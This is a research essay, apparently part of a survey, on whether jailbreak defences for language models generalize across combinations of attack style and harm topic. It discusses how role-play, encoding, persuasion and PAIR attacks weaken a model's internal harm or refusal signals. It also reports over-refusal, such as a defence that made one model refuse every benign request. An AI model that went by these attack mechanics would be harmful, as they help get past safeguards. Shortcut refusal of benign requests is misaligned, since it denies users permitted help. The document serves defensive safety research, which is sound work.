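Rainbow Teaming's search is more informative than its final grid. At each step, the system picks a prompt from one cell and chooses a different cell as the target. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the target's risk category, then its attack style. If the new prompt draws a more harmful response than the prompt already in the target cell, it replaces that prompt.

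Samvelyan and colleagues compared the full method with a version that rewrites prompts only within their own cells, and with another that writes each prompt from scratch. The full method had a higher attack success rate than either. This suggests that different pairings share some weaknesses, because if each cell had its own unrelated weakness, a successful prompt from another cell would be no better a starting point than one from the same cell.

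Still, the advantage may come partly from the variety of prompts available. The full method can draw on a hundred prompts when looking for an attack on a cell, while the same-cell version can only keep revising one. The filter that rejects close copies may also be harder to pass when the topic and style stay the same.

Shared weaknesses may also mean that the cells are less distinct than their labels suggest. Without that filter, the search reused effective prompts in many cells, and the success rate rose to 99%. An elaborate fictional setting might survive several rewrites and still do most of the work in a cell labeled "misspellings". The GPT-4 judge wouldn't notice a mismatch of topic, because it checks whether a response is unsafe in general and not whether it belongs to the cell's risk category. (A second judge, Llama Guard, does check the category and also gives high success rates.)

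The comparison gives some reason to hope that refusal training that fixes a weakness in one cell will help in others. But it shows how attacks carry over, and refusals might not carry over in the same way. A developer might train a model to refuse fraud requests set in fiction and find that a fictional setting still works for requests about weapons.

### Predicting one category from another

A related question is whether a model's behaviour on one topic predicts its failures on others. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) tested this in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, using 79 language models and 2,622 prompts in twelve categories, one of them harmless. For each category, they made lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each model's responses, then used these to place models with similar responses near each other on a map. To predict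 a model's attack success rate in another category, they averaged the rates of the five models nearest to it on the map.

The map's predictions were better than guessing the average rate for all models, whichever category Helm and colleagues used to draw it. Most were also better than guessing from other models by the same company. Harmless prompts worked about as well as the median harmful category. Helm and colleagues take this as a sign that the map captures how models behave in general rather than a weakness on particular topics.

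Some language models comply more than others overall, which corresponds to differences in m in the additive model. A model's response to almost any prompt therefore gives some information about its overall level of compliance. Helm and colleagues didn't compare attack styles within a topic, so that level could be easy to predict in their study even if every model had strong interactions between style and topic.

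One of their comparison methods, the Rasch model, is additive. It gives each language model one number for its general susceptibility and each prompt one number for its difficulty, and combines them to get the log-odds of success. With at least ten test prompts per language model, the Rasch model predicted susceptibility better than the map alone. Combining it with the map and the language model's observed success rate worked better than either alone. With five test prompts, the combination had an average error of 0.108, compared with 0.125 for the Rasch model alone. This improvement isn't clear evidence of interaction, because the full text of a response contains more information than a yes-or-no result and would improve predictions from so few prompts even if the additive model were exactly right.

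Results from one harm category can wrongly predict which model is safer overall, as two Anthropic models show. On cybersecurity, the combined success rate of tree search and persuasion was 9.24% against Opus 4.8 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. Someone who tested only that category would conclude that Fable 5.1 was much safer. But over all ten categories, the rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Franco used different attacker models against the two, so the size of these gaps is uncertain, but a stronger attacker wouldn't explain why the ranking reverses. General susceptibility predicts a lot across 79 very different models, but much less when a developer is choosing between a few strong ones.

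### How far an additive forecast can be trusted

The evidence suggests that attack style and harm topic interact, but more in some categories than in others. In the Anthropic study, an additive model, which combines the separate effects of technique and category, predicts the observed rate closely for most categories but is off by a factor of about two for a few. The results for PAIR show that even closely related techniques can differ sharply from one topic to the next. A developer can use the additive model to estimate the general level of risk, but not to rule out a dangerous pairing.

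It is unclear how much of this comes from attack style itself, because the clearest interactions involve search procedures that can adapt their wording to the topic. SORRY-Bench is better suited to this question because it uses the same requests in every style. It has only ten requests per topic, so any single cell would be too noisy to interpret, but a researcher could fit the additive model to half the requests in every cell and test it on the other half. If adding interaction terms improved the predictions for the second half, the pattern would extend beyond the particular requests used to fit it.

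## Whether a model can pass without recognizing the harm

A model can refuse a request from a held-out cell without recognizing that the request is harmful. It may react to one familiar feature, such as a role-play opening or the word "gun", because its training paired that feature with refusals. Such a model would do well on the combination split without combining what it learned about attack styles and harm topics, and it would also refuse many harmless requests.

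### One familiar cue is enough

Suppose a researcher trains a model on the combination split of the sixteen-cell grid. The training data pair harmful requests from twelve cells with refusals. They also include ordinary harmless requests with helpful answers, most of them plain questions about things like cooking or travel. A very simple rule gets all of these examples right: refuse if the request uses role play, an encoding or persuasion, or if it contains a word typical of fraud, weapons, self-harm or hacking. This is the either-cue rule. (Plain wording can't be a cue, because a model that refused every plain request would refuse nearly everything.)

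The rule also refuses all four test cells. A role-play request about weapons contains both cues, though either would be enough. A plain request about fraud has only the topic words, and an encoded request about self-harm has only the encoding if the model can't read the code. The rule would refuse the same requests if training had included them, so the combination penalty is zero in every cell.

A model can do well on each of the other splits by following only half of the rule. With a style rule, it refuses any familiar attack style, which covers most requests in the held-out harm category. With a topic rule, it refuses any familiar topic word, which can cover every request in a held-out attack family. The table shows how a model following each rule would respond to the harmful test requests. A style or topic counts as familiar only if it appears in that split's refusal training.

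| Split | Test cell | Style rule | Topic rule | Either-cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Combination** | Plain, fraud | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |
| | Role play, weapons | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| | Encoding, self-harm | Refuses | Refuses if it can decode | Refuses |
| | Persuasion, hacking | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| **Attack-family** | Encoding, each of the four topics | Answers | Refuses if it can decode | Refuses if it can decode |
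| **Harm-category** | Plain, weapons | Answers | Answers | Answers |
| | Role play, encoding or persuasion, weapons | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| **Both-new** | Encoding, weapons | Answers | Answers | Answers |

On the harm-category split, a model following the style rule would answer every plain request about weapons and refuse every disguised one. Its average attack success rate would be 25%, which looks like fairly good generalization to an unfamiliar harm. Because the average alone doesn't show this pattern, results for a held-out topic should always include a separate rate for each style.

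On the attack-family split, the topic rule works whenever the words stay readable. Encoding a question may hide its words, but putting it in the past tense or adding a string of tokens does not. The rule could therefore explain much of the result in *AttentionSwitch*, where a defence trained only on plain harmful requests stopped most other attacks. But the defended models refused only about 10% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, so they probably did more than look for suspicious words.

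The either-cue rule fails completely only in the both-new condition. A high attack success rate there still wouldn't prove that the model follows the rule, because a model that recognizes some harms can also miss an attack whose style and topic are both new.

### Harmless requests in every cell

The remedy is to add harmfulness to the grid as a third factor. Every pairing of style and topic then gets a harmful and a benign set of requests, which makes 32 cells in all. For the four test cells of the combination split, the benign counterparts could be a plain question about how to spot a scam letter, a role play in which a museum guide explains the history of gun laws, an encoded question about how to support a friend who self-harms, and a long, emotional appeal for help securing a charity's website.

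None of the three rules takes account of harm, so the predictions in the table above also apply to the benign counterparts in each cell. A model following the either-cue rule would score perfectly on harmful requests but would also refuse all four benign sets on the diagonal, an over-refusal rate of 100%.

A single number can capture this. For each cell, the researcher subtracts the refusal rate on benign requests from the refusal rate on harmful ones:

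gap = (1 − attack success rate) − over-refusal rate.

This assumes that every response to a harmful request is either a refusal or harmful help. A model that always tells harmful requests from harmless ones has a gap of 1, while any rule that ignores harm has a gap of 0, whether it refuses everything in the cell or nothing. For example, a hypothetical model with 4% attack success and 90% over-refusal has a gap of 0.06. Another with 12% attack success and 5% over-refusal has a gap of 0.83, although it looks worse on attack success, the usual measure.

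Two further kinds of harmless request show which cue a model is using. For role-play requests about weapons, the predictions are as follows.

| Request | Correct response | Style rule | Topic rule | Either-cue rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Role play, harmful request about weapons** | Refuse | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| **Role play, museum guide on gun laws** | Answer | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
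| **Role play, cooking** | Answer | Refuses | Answers | Refuses |
| **Plain question about gun laws** | Answer | Answers | Refuses | Refuses |

The museum guide is the most important of the harmless requests because it shares both the style and the topic of the harmful one. A model might answer role play about cooking and plain questions about guns, but refuse all role play about guns. That model would be combining style and topic without recognizing harm.

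The twelve training cells should also include benign counterparts. The either-cue rule then gets half the examples in those cells wrong, so training pushes the model toward a better rule. Training excludes both the harmful and the benign half of each test cell. The researcher can then train a second model on all the cells, as for the combination penalty, and measure how much the gap shrinks when training leaves a cell out.

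### What existing prompt collections cover

WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 training examples, already crosses two of the three factors. *WildTeaming at Scale*, the 2024 paper that introduced it, divides its prompts into four groups: direct harmful requests, direct harmless requests that resemble them, harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, and harmless requests disguised the same way. The paper's training experiments support using all four. Training on either direct or disguised requests improved results on the other kind, but a mixture gave the strongest protection.

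The disguises come from 16,854 jailbreak prompts that people had sent to chatbots in real conversations. The researchers used GPT-4 to identify the tactics in each prompt and found an average of 6.26. In three earlier safety-training datasets, the average was about two. To make a new jailbreak, a language model rewrites a plain request using a selection of the tactics.

Mixing tactics makes the data varied but hard to sort into a grid of tactics and topics. A prompt that uses a fictional setting, a disclaimer and an unusual format belongs in several rows. If a researcher holds out role-play requests about weapons, weapons prompts labeled with other tactics may still contain role play. The researcher could avoid this by applying one tactic at a time to WildJailbreak's direct requests, both harmful and harmless, and labeling each request with a topic.

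*XSTest* (2023) is much smaller but more closely matched. It has 250 safe questions and 200 unsafe ones, which are safe questions changed as little as possible to make them unsafe. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, becomes "kill a person". According to *aiXamine* (2025), some of the ten types of safe question use a dangerous word in a harmless sense, while others use its dangerous sense for a harmless target, such as weeds in a garden.

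Every XSTest prompt is a single question in plain English, so the set can show whether a model refuses based on topic but not whether it refuses based on style. A model might answer all 250 safe questions and still refuse every harmless role play. Restating all 450 questions in each of the other three styles would bring the set to 1,800 prompts and test for both, though the researcher would have to check that each restatement kept the small difference between a safe question and its unsafe counterpart.

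### Evidence that shortcuts are common

The clearest evidence that learners take shortcuts like these comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate malicious from harmless prompts. The probes were about 99% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets but much less accurate on other malicious datasets. For example, the accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-70B, trained on one set of forbidden questions and one set of ordinary instructions, fell from 99.4% to 0.4% on AdvBench.

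The probe's accuracy of 0.4% is far worse than guessing, because it labeled almost every harmful AdvBench prompt as harmless. AdvBench contains only instructions, and the probe probably learned to treat instructions as safe because its malicious training examples were questions and its harmless ones were mostly instructions.

Further tests by Wang and colleagues found that the probes followed both halves of the either-cue rule. The researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still labeled between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts as malicious. When the researchers paraphrased the harmless prompts to remove that structure, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%, which suggests that the probes had been reacting to form. The probes had also learned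 trigger words, since they flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe questions.

The language models did far better than the probes when asked directly whether a prompt was safe, with accuracy of at least 96.5% on two harmful and two harmless datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models understand harmfulness even though the probes miss it. That may be true, but the harmless datasets contained ordinary instructions, so a model that only looked for dangerous words could also have scored well. Asking the models about the prompts with replaced content and about XSTest would have been a better test.

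More varied training data reduce the problem but don't remove it. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) trained probes on 18 datasets, holding out one at a time. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.996 on test prompts from the training datasets and 0.912 on prompts from a held-out dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features in the classifiers depended on particular datasets being in training.

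Six of Fomin's datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so any sign of which dataset a prompt came from also revealed its label. A grid with benign counterparts can have the same problem. If the harmful requests come from a benchmark and the harmless ones from a language model told to write safe questions, the model being tested can learn to tell the two sources apart. The safest approach is to have the same people write both halves of each pair and then restate both with the same templates.

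A probe is much simpler than a language model, so these failures don't prove that refusal training has the same effect. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence about refusal training itself in *HARC*. They fine-tuned two models on harmful requests paired with refusals and on harmless conversations from a general chat dataset. They then measured attack success across four kinds of jailbreak, and over-refusal on XSTest. The table compares this standard fine-tuning with RepBend, an existing defence that alters a model's internal activations, and with HARC, their own method.

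| | Average attack success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B, original** | 43.0% | 10.9% |
| **Standard fine-tuning** | 15.7% | 23.9% |
| **RepBend** | 7.8% | 87.8% |
| **HARC** | 9.2% | 3.5% |
| **Qwen-2.5-7B, original** | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| **Standard fine-tuning** | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| **RepBend** | 1.9% | 100.0% |
| **HARC** | 13.3% | 2.6% |

Standard fine-tuning more than doubled over-refusal in both models. Learning to refuse by topic would have this effect, since general chat data include few harmless questions that contain dangerous words. But HARC reduced over-refusal with the same training examples, so a model can learn a topic rule from these data but doesn't have to.

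RepBend has the best average on Qwen by attack success alone, but its XSTest result shows that the model refused everything. The model's score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, barely changed (76.3%, against 76.4% for the original model), so MMLU would not have revealed this. Its score on a test of open-ended conversation fell from 0.824 to 0.100.

In a jailbreak benchmark by Maple and colleagues, three of the eight systems gave fewer unsafe responses to attack prompts than to plain requests. A system that refused prompts because of their style would produce this pattern. Maple and colleagues suggest that developers may train a system to recognize the marks of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when its content is benign. They also list other possible explanations, including real robustness, failure to understand the altered prompts, and errors by the automated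 judge.

Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside capability scores, so that a system can't look safe by doing nothing. But most capability tests use plain questions, which a system that refuses based on attack style alone would answer normally. A more direct check would be to apply the same attack styles to harmless requests and see whether the system refuses them.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

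Testing a model on harmful requests and their benign counterparts shows whether it distinguishes between them. If it doesn't, its internal activations may help explain why, because recognizing harm and refusing seem to be partly separate processes.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, recorded activations in three small chat models at two points. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the fixed text that comes after every request, just before the model's reply. At each point they calculated the average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless ones that it answered. They then scored other requests by which average they were closer to:

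s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_harmless).

Here h is the activation for the new request, each μ is one of the averages, and cos is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A positive score means the request looks more like the harmful ones.

The informative cases were those where the model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of the request, the activations in these cases were mostly closer to the average for the request's true category, harmful or harmless. Just before the reply, the grouping reversed to match whether the model was about to answer or refuse. A model can therefore refuse a harmless XSTest question even when its earlier activations grouped with those for harmless requests. This fits the idea that a superficial cue can trigger refusal directly.

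Zhao and colleagues tested whether the signals affect behaviour differently by asking the models whether a harmless instruction could cause harm. Moving the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes. Moving them along the refusal direction generally left the answer at no, even though it made the models refuse ordinary requests.

Chua and colleagues measured both signals in three kinds of successful jailbreak and found that attacks can suppress either signal or both. Prompts that gave the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal strong. Prompts rewritten by PAIR suppressed the harm signal but left the refusal signal active. Prompts that hid the request in computer code (CodeAttack) suppressed both, leaving signals much like those for harmless prompts. Once the model began to write a harmful answer, both signals were strong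 for the persona and PAIR attacks but only moderate for CodeAttack.

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, studied role play more closely. Their design includes the third factor because they wrote a benign counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. They presented both versions in plain form and inside four role-play wrappers. Across four models, average refusal rates for harmful requests ranged from 41.0% to 99.4% in plain form and were at most 10.4% inside the wrappers.

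They measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and benign requests survived the role play. If r is the average difference for plain requests and δ the average difference for wrapped ones, the share that survives is

ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖².

A ρ of 1 means the difference is as strong as before in the same direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction. In three models, for AdvBench requests that the models refused without role play but not with it, ρ was 0.75–0.80 over the words of the request but only 0.09–0.14 just before the reply. For requests that the models still refused with role play, ρ just before the reply was 0.26–0.30. Role play seems to leave most of the harm signal in place but weaken its influence on the reply.

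When Chowdhury and colleagues restored the missing difference just before the reply, refusal returned, in some settings for every request. That figure is too optimistic because they had calculated the correction from the same requests. But changes at this point also increased refusal in later experiments on requests they had kept separate.

*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024), an earlier study, found more overlap between attacks. It calculated how each type of jailbreak shifted a model's activations, then subtracted that shift while the model answered previously successful prompts of other types. Depending on the jailbreak type and model, the subtraction reduced average success to between 0% and 14%, while subtracting a random vector left it between 57% and 71%. This suggests that very different attacks have a common effect inside the model.

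### Which new pairings should be hard

These findings lead to different predictions for the cells of a combination split. If role play leaves the harm signal intact and weakens only its influence on refusal, training on role-play requests about fraud, self-harm and hacking could restore that influence. The training should also work for role-play requests about weapons, because Zhao and colleagues found that refusal signals are similar across kinds of harm. The combination penalty for those requests would then be small, and the model would still answer the museum guide.

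Encoded requests could be harder. If an encoding hides the harm signal, as CodeAttack does, the model has to learn to detect harm in that encoding. Zhao and colleagues found that harm signals differ more between risk categories than refusal signals do. Learning to recognize fraud, weapons and hacking in code may therefore help the model less with recognizing self-harm in code, and leaving that combination out of training would then hurt performance on it more.

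HARC gives this prediction some indirect support. It trains a model so that the harm and refusal signals become active together on harmful requests. On Llama, it reduced attack success from 47.0% to 6.0% for PAIR and from 65.5% to 1.0% for persuasion, but only from 35.0% to 29.0% for CodeAttack. Chua and colleagues explain that the method strengthens an existing harm signal and can do little where the signal is missing. However, this comparison is between attack styles, and none of these studies held out a pairing of style and topic.

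The evidence is less clear for persuasion. Zhao and colleagues found that it sometimes suppresses the harm signal, which should make new pairings harder to refuse, but HARC stopped almost all the persuasion attacks. The reason may be that HARC also trains on activations during the reply, when the harm signal often returns. Ordinary refusal training might not use that later signal.

A researcher can test these predictions by comparing the average combination penalty for the role-play row with the average for the encoding row. If both are near zero, the researcher can use benign counterparts to check whether the model recognizes harm in all these pairings or is following the either-cue rule.

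### Reading the signals with care

A signal that researchers call "harm" may partly represent something else. Chua and colleagues calculated their harm signal from AdvBench requests and general chat, which differ in form as well as harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues likewise compared harmful benchmarks with ordinary instructions. Contrasts of this kind produced misleading probes in a study by Wang and colleagues, who found that malicious prompts and their harmless rewrites had similar activations.

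Zhao and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Their harm signal correctly classified between 78.5% and 100% of the harmless XSTest questions that the models had refused, so it doesn't just respond to dangerous words. It was much less reliable on persuasion, where it missed between 25% and 58% of successful attacks. Chowdhury and colleagues' matched pairs are a better basis for calculating a harm signal, although one supposedly benign request was harmful and another made no sense.

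The conclusion also depends on which token is used for the measurement. Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks usually reduce a model's perception of harm, which seems to contradict the finding that many attacks leave it intact. But their main measurement used the marker at the end of the instruction, where activations may reflect refusal more than harm. Because of this, they repeated the analysis with an average over all the tokens, so the choice of token may explain only part of the disagreement. They also studied different models and attacks.

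An active refusal signal does not guarantee a refusal either. The PAIR prompts that Chua and colleagues studied had succeeded even though the refusal signal was active before the reply. Changing a signal can also cause unwanted refusals. When Chowdhury and colleagues reversed the internal effect of the role-play scenario, refusal of benign requests rose by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma.

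For a held-out cell, the researcher should calculate the harm signal from matched pairs in the training cells, then apply it to both halves of the test cell. Suppose the model refuses both the role-play request for a weapon and the harmless museum guide request. If the signal is high for both, the model probably can't tell them apart. If it is high only for the weapon request, the model may have recognized the difference and refused the museum guide request anyway. In that case, further training should focus on how the model responds to harmless role play.

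## How results depend on the combinations seen in training

Even if a model refuses the harmful requests in every held-out cell and answers their benign counterparts, that result may depend on how many cells training covered. In the sixteen-cell example, training covers twelve cells, and the same model might fail if training covered only seven or eight. A developer working with the 924 pairings in SORRY-Bench is unlikely to cover three quarters of them, so a pass on the sixteen-cell grid could be misleading.

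### Predicting one cell from three others

In theory, training on a few combinations can be enough. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with pictures of waterbirds or landbirds against a background of water or land. Training covers three of the four combinations, and waterbirds on land appear only in the test.

They assume that the data follow an additive energy distribution. For a request x with style s and topic t, this means

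p(x | s, t) = exp(−E_style(x, s) − E_topic(x, t)) / Z(s, t).

Here p is the probability of the request among all requests in its cell. Each E is an energy, a number that is low when the text fits the style or topic well, and Z makes the probabilities in the cell add up to 1. The crucial assumption is that the energy for weapons is the same function in every row of the grid, so the features that mark a text as a weapons request count equally in a plain question and in role play.

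Suppose training covers plain requests about fraud, plain requests about weapons, and role-play requests about fraud. If we add the energies of the last two cells and subtract those of the first, the terms for plain wording and fraud cancel out. Only the terms for role play and weapons remain, so

log p(x | role play, weapons) = log p(x | role play, fraud) + log p(x | plain, weapons) − log p(x | plain, fraud) + constant.

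The constant is the same for every request and simply makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Mahajan and colleagues generalize this by writing each group as a list of zeros and ones. The first two numbers are 1, 0 for a waterbird and 0, 1 for a landbird, and the last two are 1, 0 for water and 0, 1 for land. The missing group, waterbirds on land, is then

[1, 0, 0, 1] = [1, 0, 1, 0] + [0, 1, 0, 1] − [0, 1, 1, 0].

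The weights on the right are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to 1. The discrete affine hull of the training groups is the set of all groups we can build from them this way, using positive or negative weights that add up to 1.

They prove in their first theorem that if a learned distribution has the additive form, like the true one, and matches the true one in every training group, it also matches in every group in the hull. The learned and true energies in a training group can differ only by a constant, since any other difference would change the probabilities. A weighted sum of the learned energies is therefore also correct up to a constant, which disappears when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1.

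### Styles and topics as a network

With two factors, a drawing can show which cells are in the hull. It has a point for each style and each topic, and a line between a style and a topic if training includes their cell. The theorem covers an unseen cell exactly when a path of lines connects its style to its topic.

In the example above, the path runs from role play to fraud to plain wording to weapons. The prediction for the missing cell is the first line's cell, minus the second's, plus the third's, and so on along the path. Each style or topic between the two ends is added once and subtracted once, so only the ends remain. A path from a style to a topic always has an odd number of lines, so the weights of +1 and −1 add up to 1.

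If no path connects role play to weapons, two learned distributions can agree perfectly on the training data and still disagree on role-play requests about weapons. Role play and all the styles and topics connected to it form a group that excludes weapons. Adding a function of x to the energies of the group's styles and subtracting it from the energies of its topics leaves the energy of every training cell unchanged, because each cell has either both its style and its topic in the group or neither. But this changes the energy of role-play requests about weapons, because only role play is in the group.

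Mahajan and colleagues give the same result in their appendix using a different drawing, which has a point for each training cell and a line between any two cells that share a style or a topic. A cell is in the hull if its style and its topic both occur within one connected group of training cells. The two drawings are equivalent because two lines in the first drawing meet at a point exactly when their cells share a style or a topic.

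The table applies this condition to several ways of choosing training cells from the sixteen.

| Training cells | Number of training cells | Test cells with a path |
|---|---|---|
| **Combination split** | 12 | 4 of 4 |
| **Plain row and fraud column** | 7 | 9 of 9 |
| **Two separate blocks** | 8 | 0 of 8 |
| **Attack-family split** | 12 | 0 of 4 |
| **Harm-category split** | 12 | 0 of 4 |
| **Both-new** | 9 | 0 of 1 |

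Seven cells are the minimum, because connecting eight points (four styles and four topics) takes at least seven lines. Plain requests on all four topics and fraud requests in all four styles are enough. The same reasoning gives a minimum of 64 cells for the 21 styles and 44 topics in SORRY-Bench, or 7% of the pairings.

Results depend on which cells are used in training, as well as how many. Of the 11,440 ways to choose seven cells from sixteen, only 4,096, or about 36%, connect every style to every topic, either directly or through other cells. In the two-block design, training includes plain and role-play requests about fraud and weapons, and encoded and persuasive requests about self-harm and hacking. Every style and topic appears twice, so the atom divergence is 0 and the compound divergence is 1, as in the combination split. But the two blocks share no style or topic, so nothing connects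 them. The divergence measures of Keysers and colleagues therefore can't detect this problem.

Leaving out the encoding row removes every line between encoding and a topic, so the theorem covers none of the test cells, however many other cells are in training. Adding one cell, such as encoded requests about fraud, would create a path from encoding to each of the other three topics, and the theorem would then cover those cells. In the ideal case, a developer could therefore extend refusals to a new style with examples from only one topic.

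Predictions from seven cells are still much less reliable than predictions from twelve. With the plain row and the fraud column, only one path leads to each test cell. In the combination split, six paths of three lines lead to each one, so an unusual result in one training cell matters less. Seven cells arranged as a staircase across the grid also connect every style and topic, but the path between the two ends has seven lines. If the cell estimates have independent errors of the same size, the prediction's error is about 1.7 times that size for three lines and 2.6 times for seven.

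### From the theorem to trained models

The theorem is about distributions of data, not about language models learning to refuse. A second theorem extends it to a classifier that predicts each input's group. The method that gives the paper its name first trains a classifier with a separate energy for each value of each attribute, then calculates a new offset for every group, including those with no training examples. The result is correct for every group in the hull if the trained classifier was exactly right on the training groups and the researcher knows how common each group is in the test data.

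Refusal training doesn't meet these conditions, because it doesn't teach a model to name the style and topic of a request and has no step that recalculates offsets for missing cells. But refusing is easier than identifying the cell, so a model might succeed where the theorem gives no guarantee.

The proof also assumes that any input could occur in any group, even if very rarely, and that the model has learned the right probabilities for all of them, which is hard to satisfy with text. For example, the formula for a role-play request about weapons depends on how likely the same text would be as a role-play request about fraud. That probability is practically zero, and no realistic training set would be enough to check whether the model has estimated it correctly. Mahajan and colleagues illustrate their method with four overlapping clouds of points, with neighbouring centres two units apart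 and a standard deviation of one, so some training points fall in the region of the missing group. Harmful requests from different combinations of style and topic overlap much less.

Their experiments show how far standard training can fall short even when a path exists. They removed one group at a time from several datasets and measured each classifier's accuracy on its worst group. The table gives this accuracy in percent, averaged over the choice of missing group. Standard training here means training a pretrained network to predict the main label.

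| Dataset | Standard, all groups | Standard, one missing | New method, all groups | New method, one missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds (bird, background)** | 62.3 | 43.0 | 86.0 | 78.7 |
| **CelebA (hair colour, gender)** | 52.0 | 39.0 | 89.0 | 81.8 |
| **MetaShift (cat or dog, indoors or outdoors)** | 63.0 | 60.5 | 74.7 | 73.4 |
| **MultiNLI (logical relation, negation)** | 68.0 | 7.5 | 74.7 | 58.7 |
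| **CivilComments (toxicity, demographic group)** | 61.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 67.9 |

Removing a single cell never disconnects the network in these datasets, so a path always led to the missing group. Even so, standard training lost 60.5 points on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, while the new method lost 16. Without the method's second step, which recalculates the offsets, its accuracy with one group missing fell from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds and from 58.7% to 30.4% on MultiNLI.

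These losses only roughly measure the combination penalty, because the worst group isn't always the missing one and removing a group also reduces the amount of training data. CivilComments is the dataset closest to safety training, since the classifier has to recognize toxic comments about different groups of people. Its losses were fairly small, but its task is to label comments rather than refuse requests.

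The bird pictures also show why a refusal experiment should leave out both the harmful and the harmless requests in a test cell. When training has no waterbirds on land, every land background comes with a landbird, and a classifier can learn to rely on the background. Similarly, if training left out harmful role-play requests about weapons but kept harmless ones like the museum guide, all role play about weapons in training would be harmless, so the model might learn to answer it.

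Changing the training method cannot remove the need for assumptions of this kind. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove a "no free lunch" theorem in *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization*. Averaged over all possible rules for combining two factors, no learning method finds the correct rule more often than another with an equally large set of candidate solutions. A method can do well only on combinations that follow the kind of rule it is biased towards.

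They also describe a "generative effect", in which combining two concepts produces something that neither has alone. For example, a war story can make talk of weapons seem ordinary, but not talk of tax fraud. An additive distribution has no separate term for such an effect, so a prediction from other cells could miss it.

### More combinations with the same amount of data

In *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) directly tested how results change as the training data covers more combinations. They trained networks to identify both the object in an image and the angle from which it was viewed. One dataset has photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions, which makes 36 combinations.

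They held out one cell in each row and column for testing, like the diagonal of the sixteen-cell grid. They built several training sets from the remaining cells, each with the same number of cells from every row and column. Every training set had the same total number of images, so sets with more combinations had fewer images of each.

Accuracy on the held-out combinations rose substantially as training covered more combinations, while accuracy on new images of the training combinations fell. The pattern held for rendered cars and for handwritten digits of different sizes and positions. The researchers checked whether the additional combinations helped just by including angles closer to those in the test, and found that this didn't explain the result.

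The path condition alone would lead us to expect a sudden improvement instead. On a six-by-six grid, any training set with at least four cells in every row and column connects all the categories and viewpoints, so further cells shouldn't matter. Madan and colleagues report that combined accuracy for category and viewpoint rose consistently with the number of combinations. This suggests that ordinary networks benefit from far more combinations than the theoretical minimum. (Accuracy on each task separately didn't always rise, which they attribute to the random choice of cells.)

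The falling accuracy on familiar combinations makes the combination penalty harder to interpret. As training spreads the same number of prompts over more cells, results may improve on held-out cells and get worse on included ones. Both changes would shrink the penalty, but only the first is better generalization. Researchers who compare grids of different sizes should therefore report the attack success rates on held-out and included cells, as well as the difference between them.

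Madan and colleagues also compared one network trained on both tasks with two separate networks, each trained on one task. The shared network did as well or slightly better on combinations seen in training, but the separate networks did much better on unseen ones. Doubling the width of the shared network made little difference, so the separate networks weren't better just because they had more neurons.

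Their explanation is that separate networks develop more specialized neurons. For a neuron that responds to categories, they define

selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b),

invariance = 1 − (highest − lowest),

specialization = √(selectivity × invariance).

Here a is the neuron's average activity for the category it responds to most, b is its average for the other categories, and "highest" and "lowest" are its average activity for the preferred category at the viewpoints where it responds most and least. Activity is scaled from 0 to 1. A neuron with a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and a range of 0.3 across viewpoints has a specialization of √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.65. Specialization rose along with accuracy on unseen combinations, though this correlation doesn't prove that specialization caused the improvement.

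For refusals, the corresponding neuron would respond to harm regardless of attack style. A language model still has to detect style, because it must recognize role play to answer harmless role play well. In that respect it resembles the shared network, which did worse on new combinations. But Madan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch, whereas a pretrained language model may have learned to separate harm from style before refusal training starts.

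### Good results without a path

Pretraining can make up for a grid that has no paths. In *Parameter Space Factorization for Zero-Shot Learning across Tasks and Languages*, Ponti, Vulić and colleagues (2020) trained models in 33 languages on two tasks, labeling each word's part of speech and finding the names of people, places and organizations. They held out half of the 66 task-language pairs, then swapped the halves.

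There were only two tasks, and training included each language with exactly one of them. The held-out pairs matched languages with the other task. In the network drawing, the languages therefore form two separate stars, one around each task, and no path connects the language and task of any held-out pair. For example, if training has Wolof only for parts of speech, there is no path from Wolof to name finding.

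The models still did fairly well. Their method learns one set of numbers for each task and another for each language, then combines them. It averaged about 65% accuracy at labeling parts of speech and an F1 score of 86–87 out of 100 at finding names. (F1 combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are correct.) A simpler method, with one classifier per task for all languages, scored 64.0% and 85.7, so most of the success came from something other than recombining tasks and languages.

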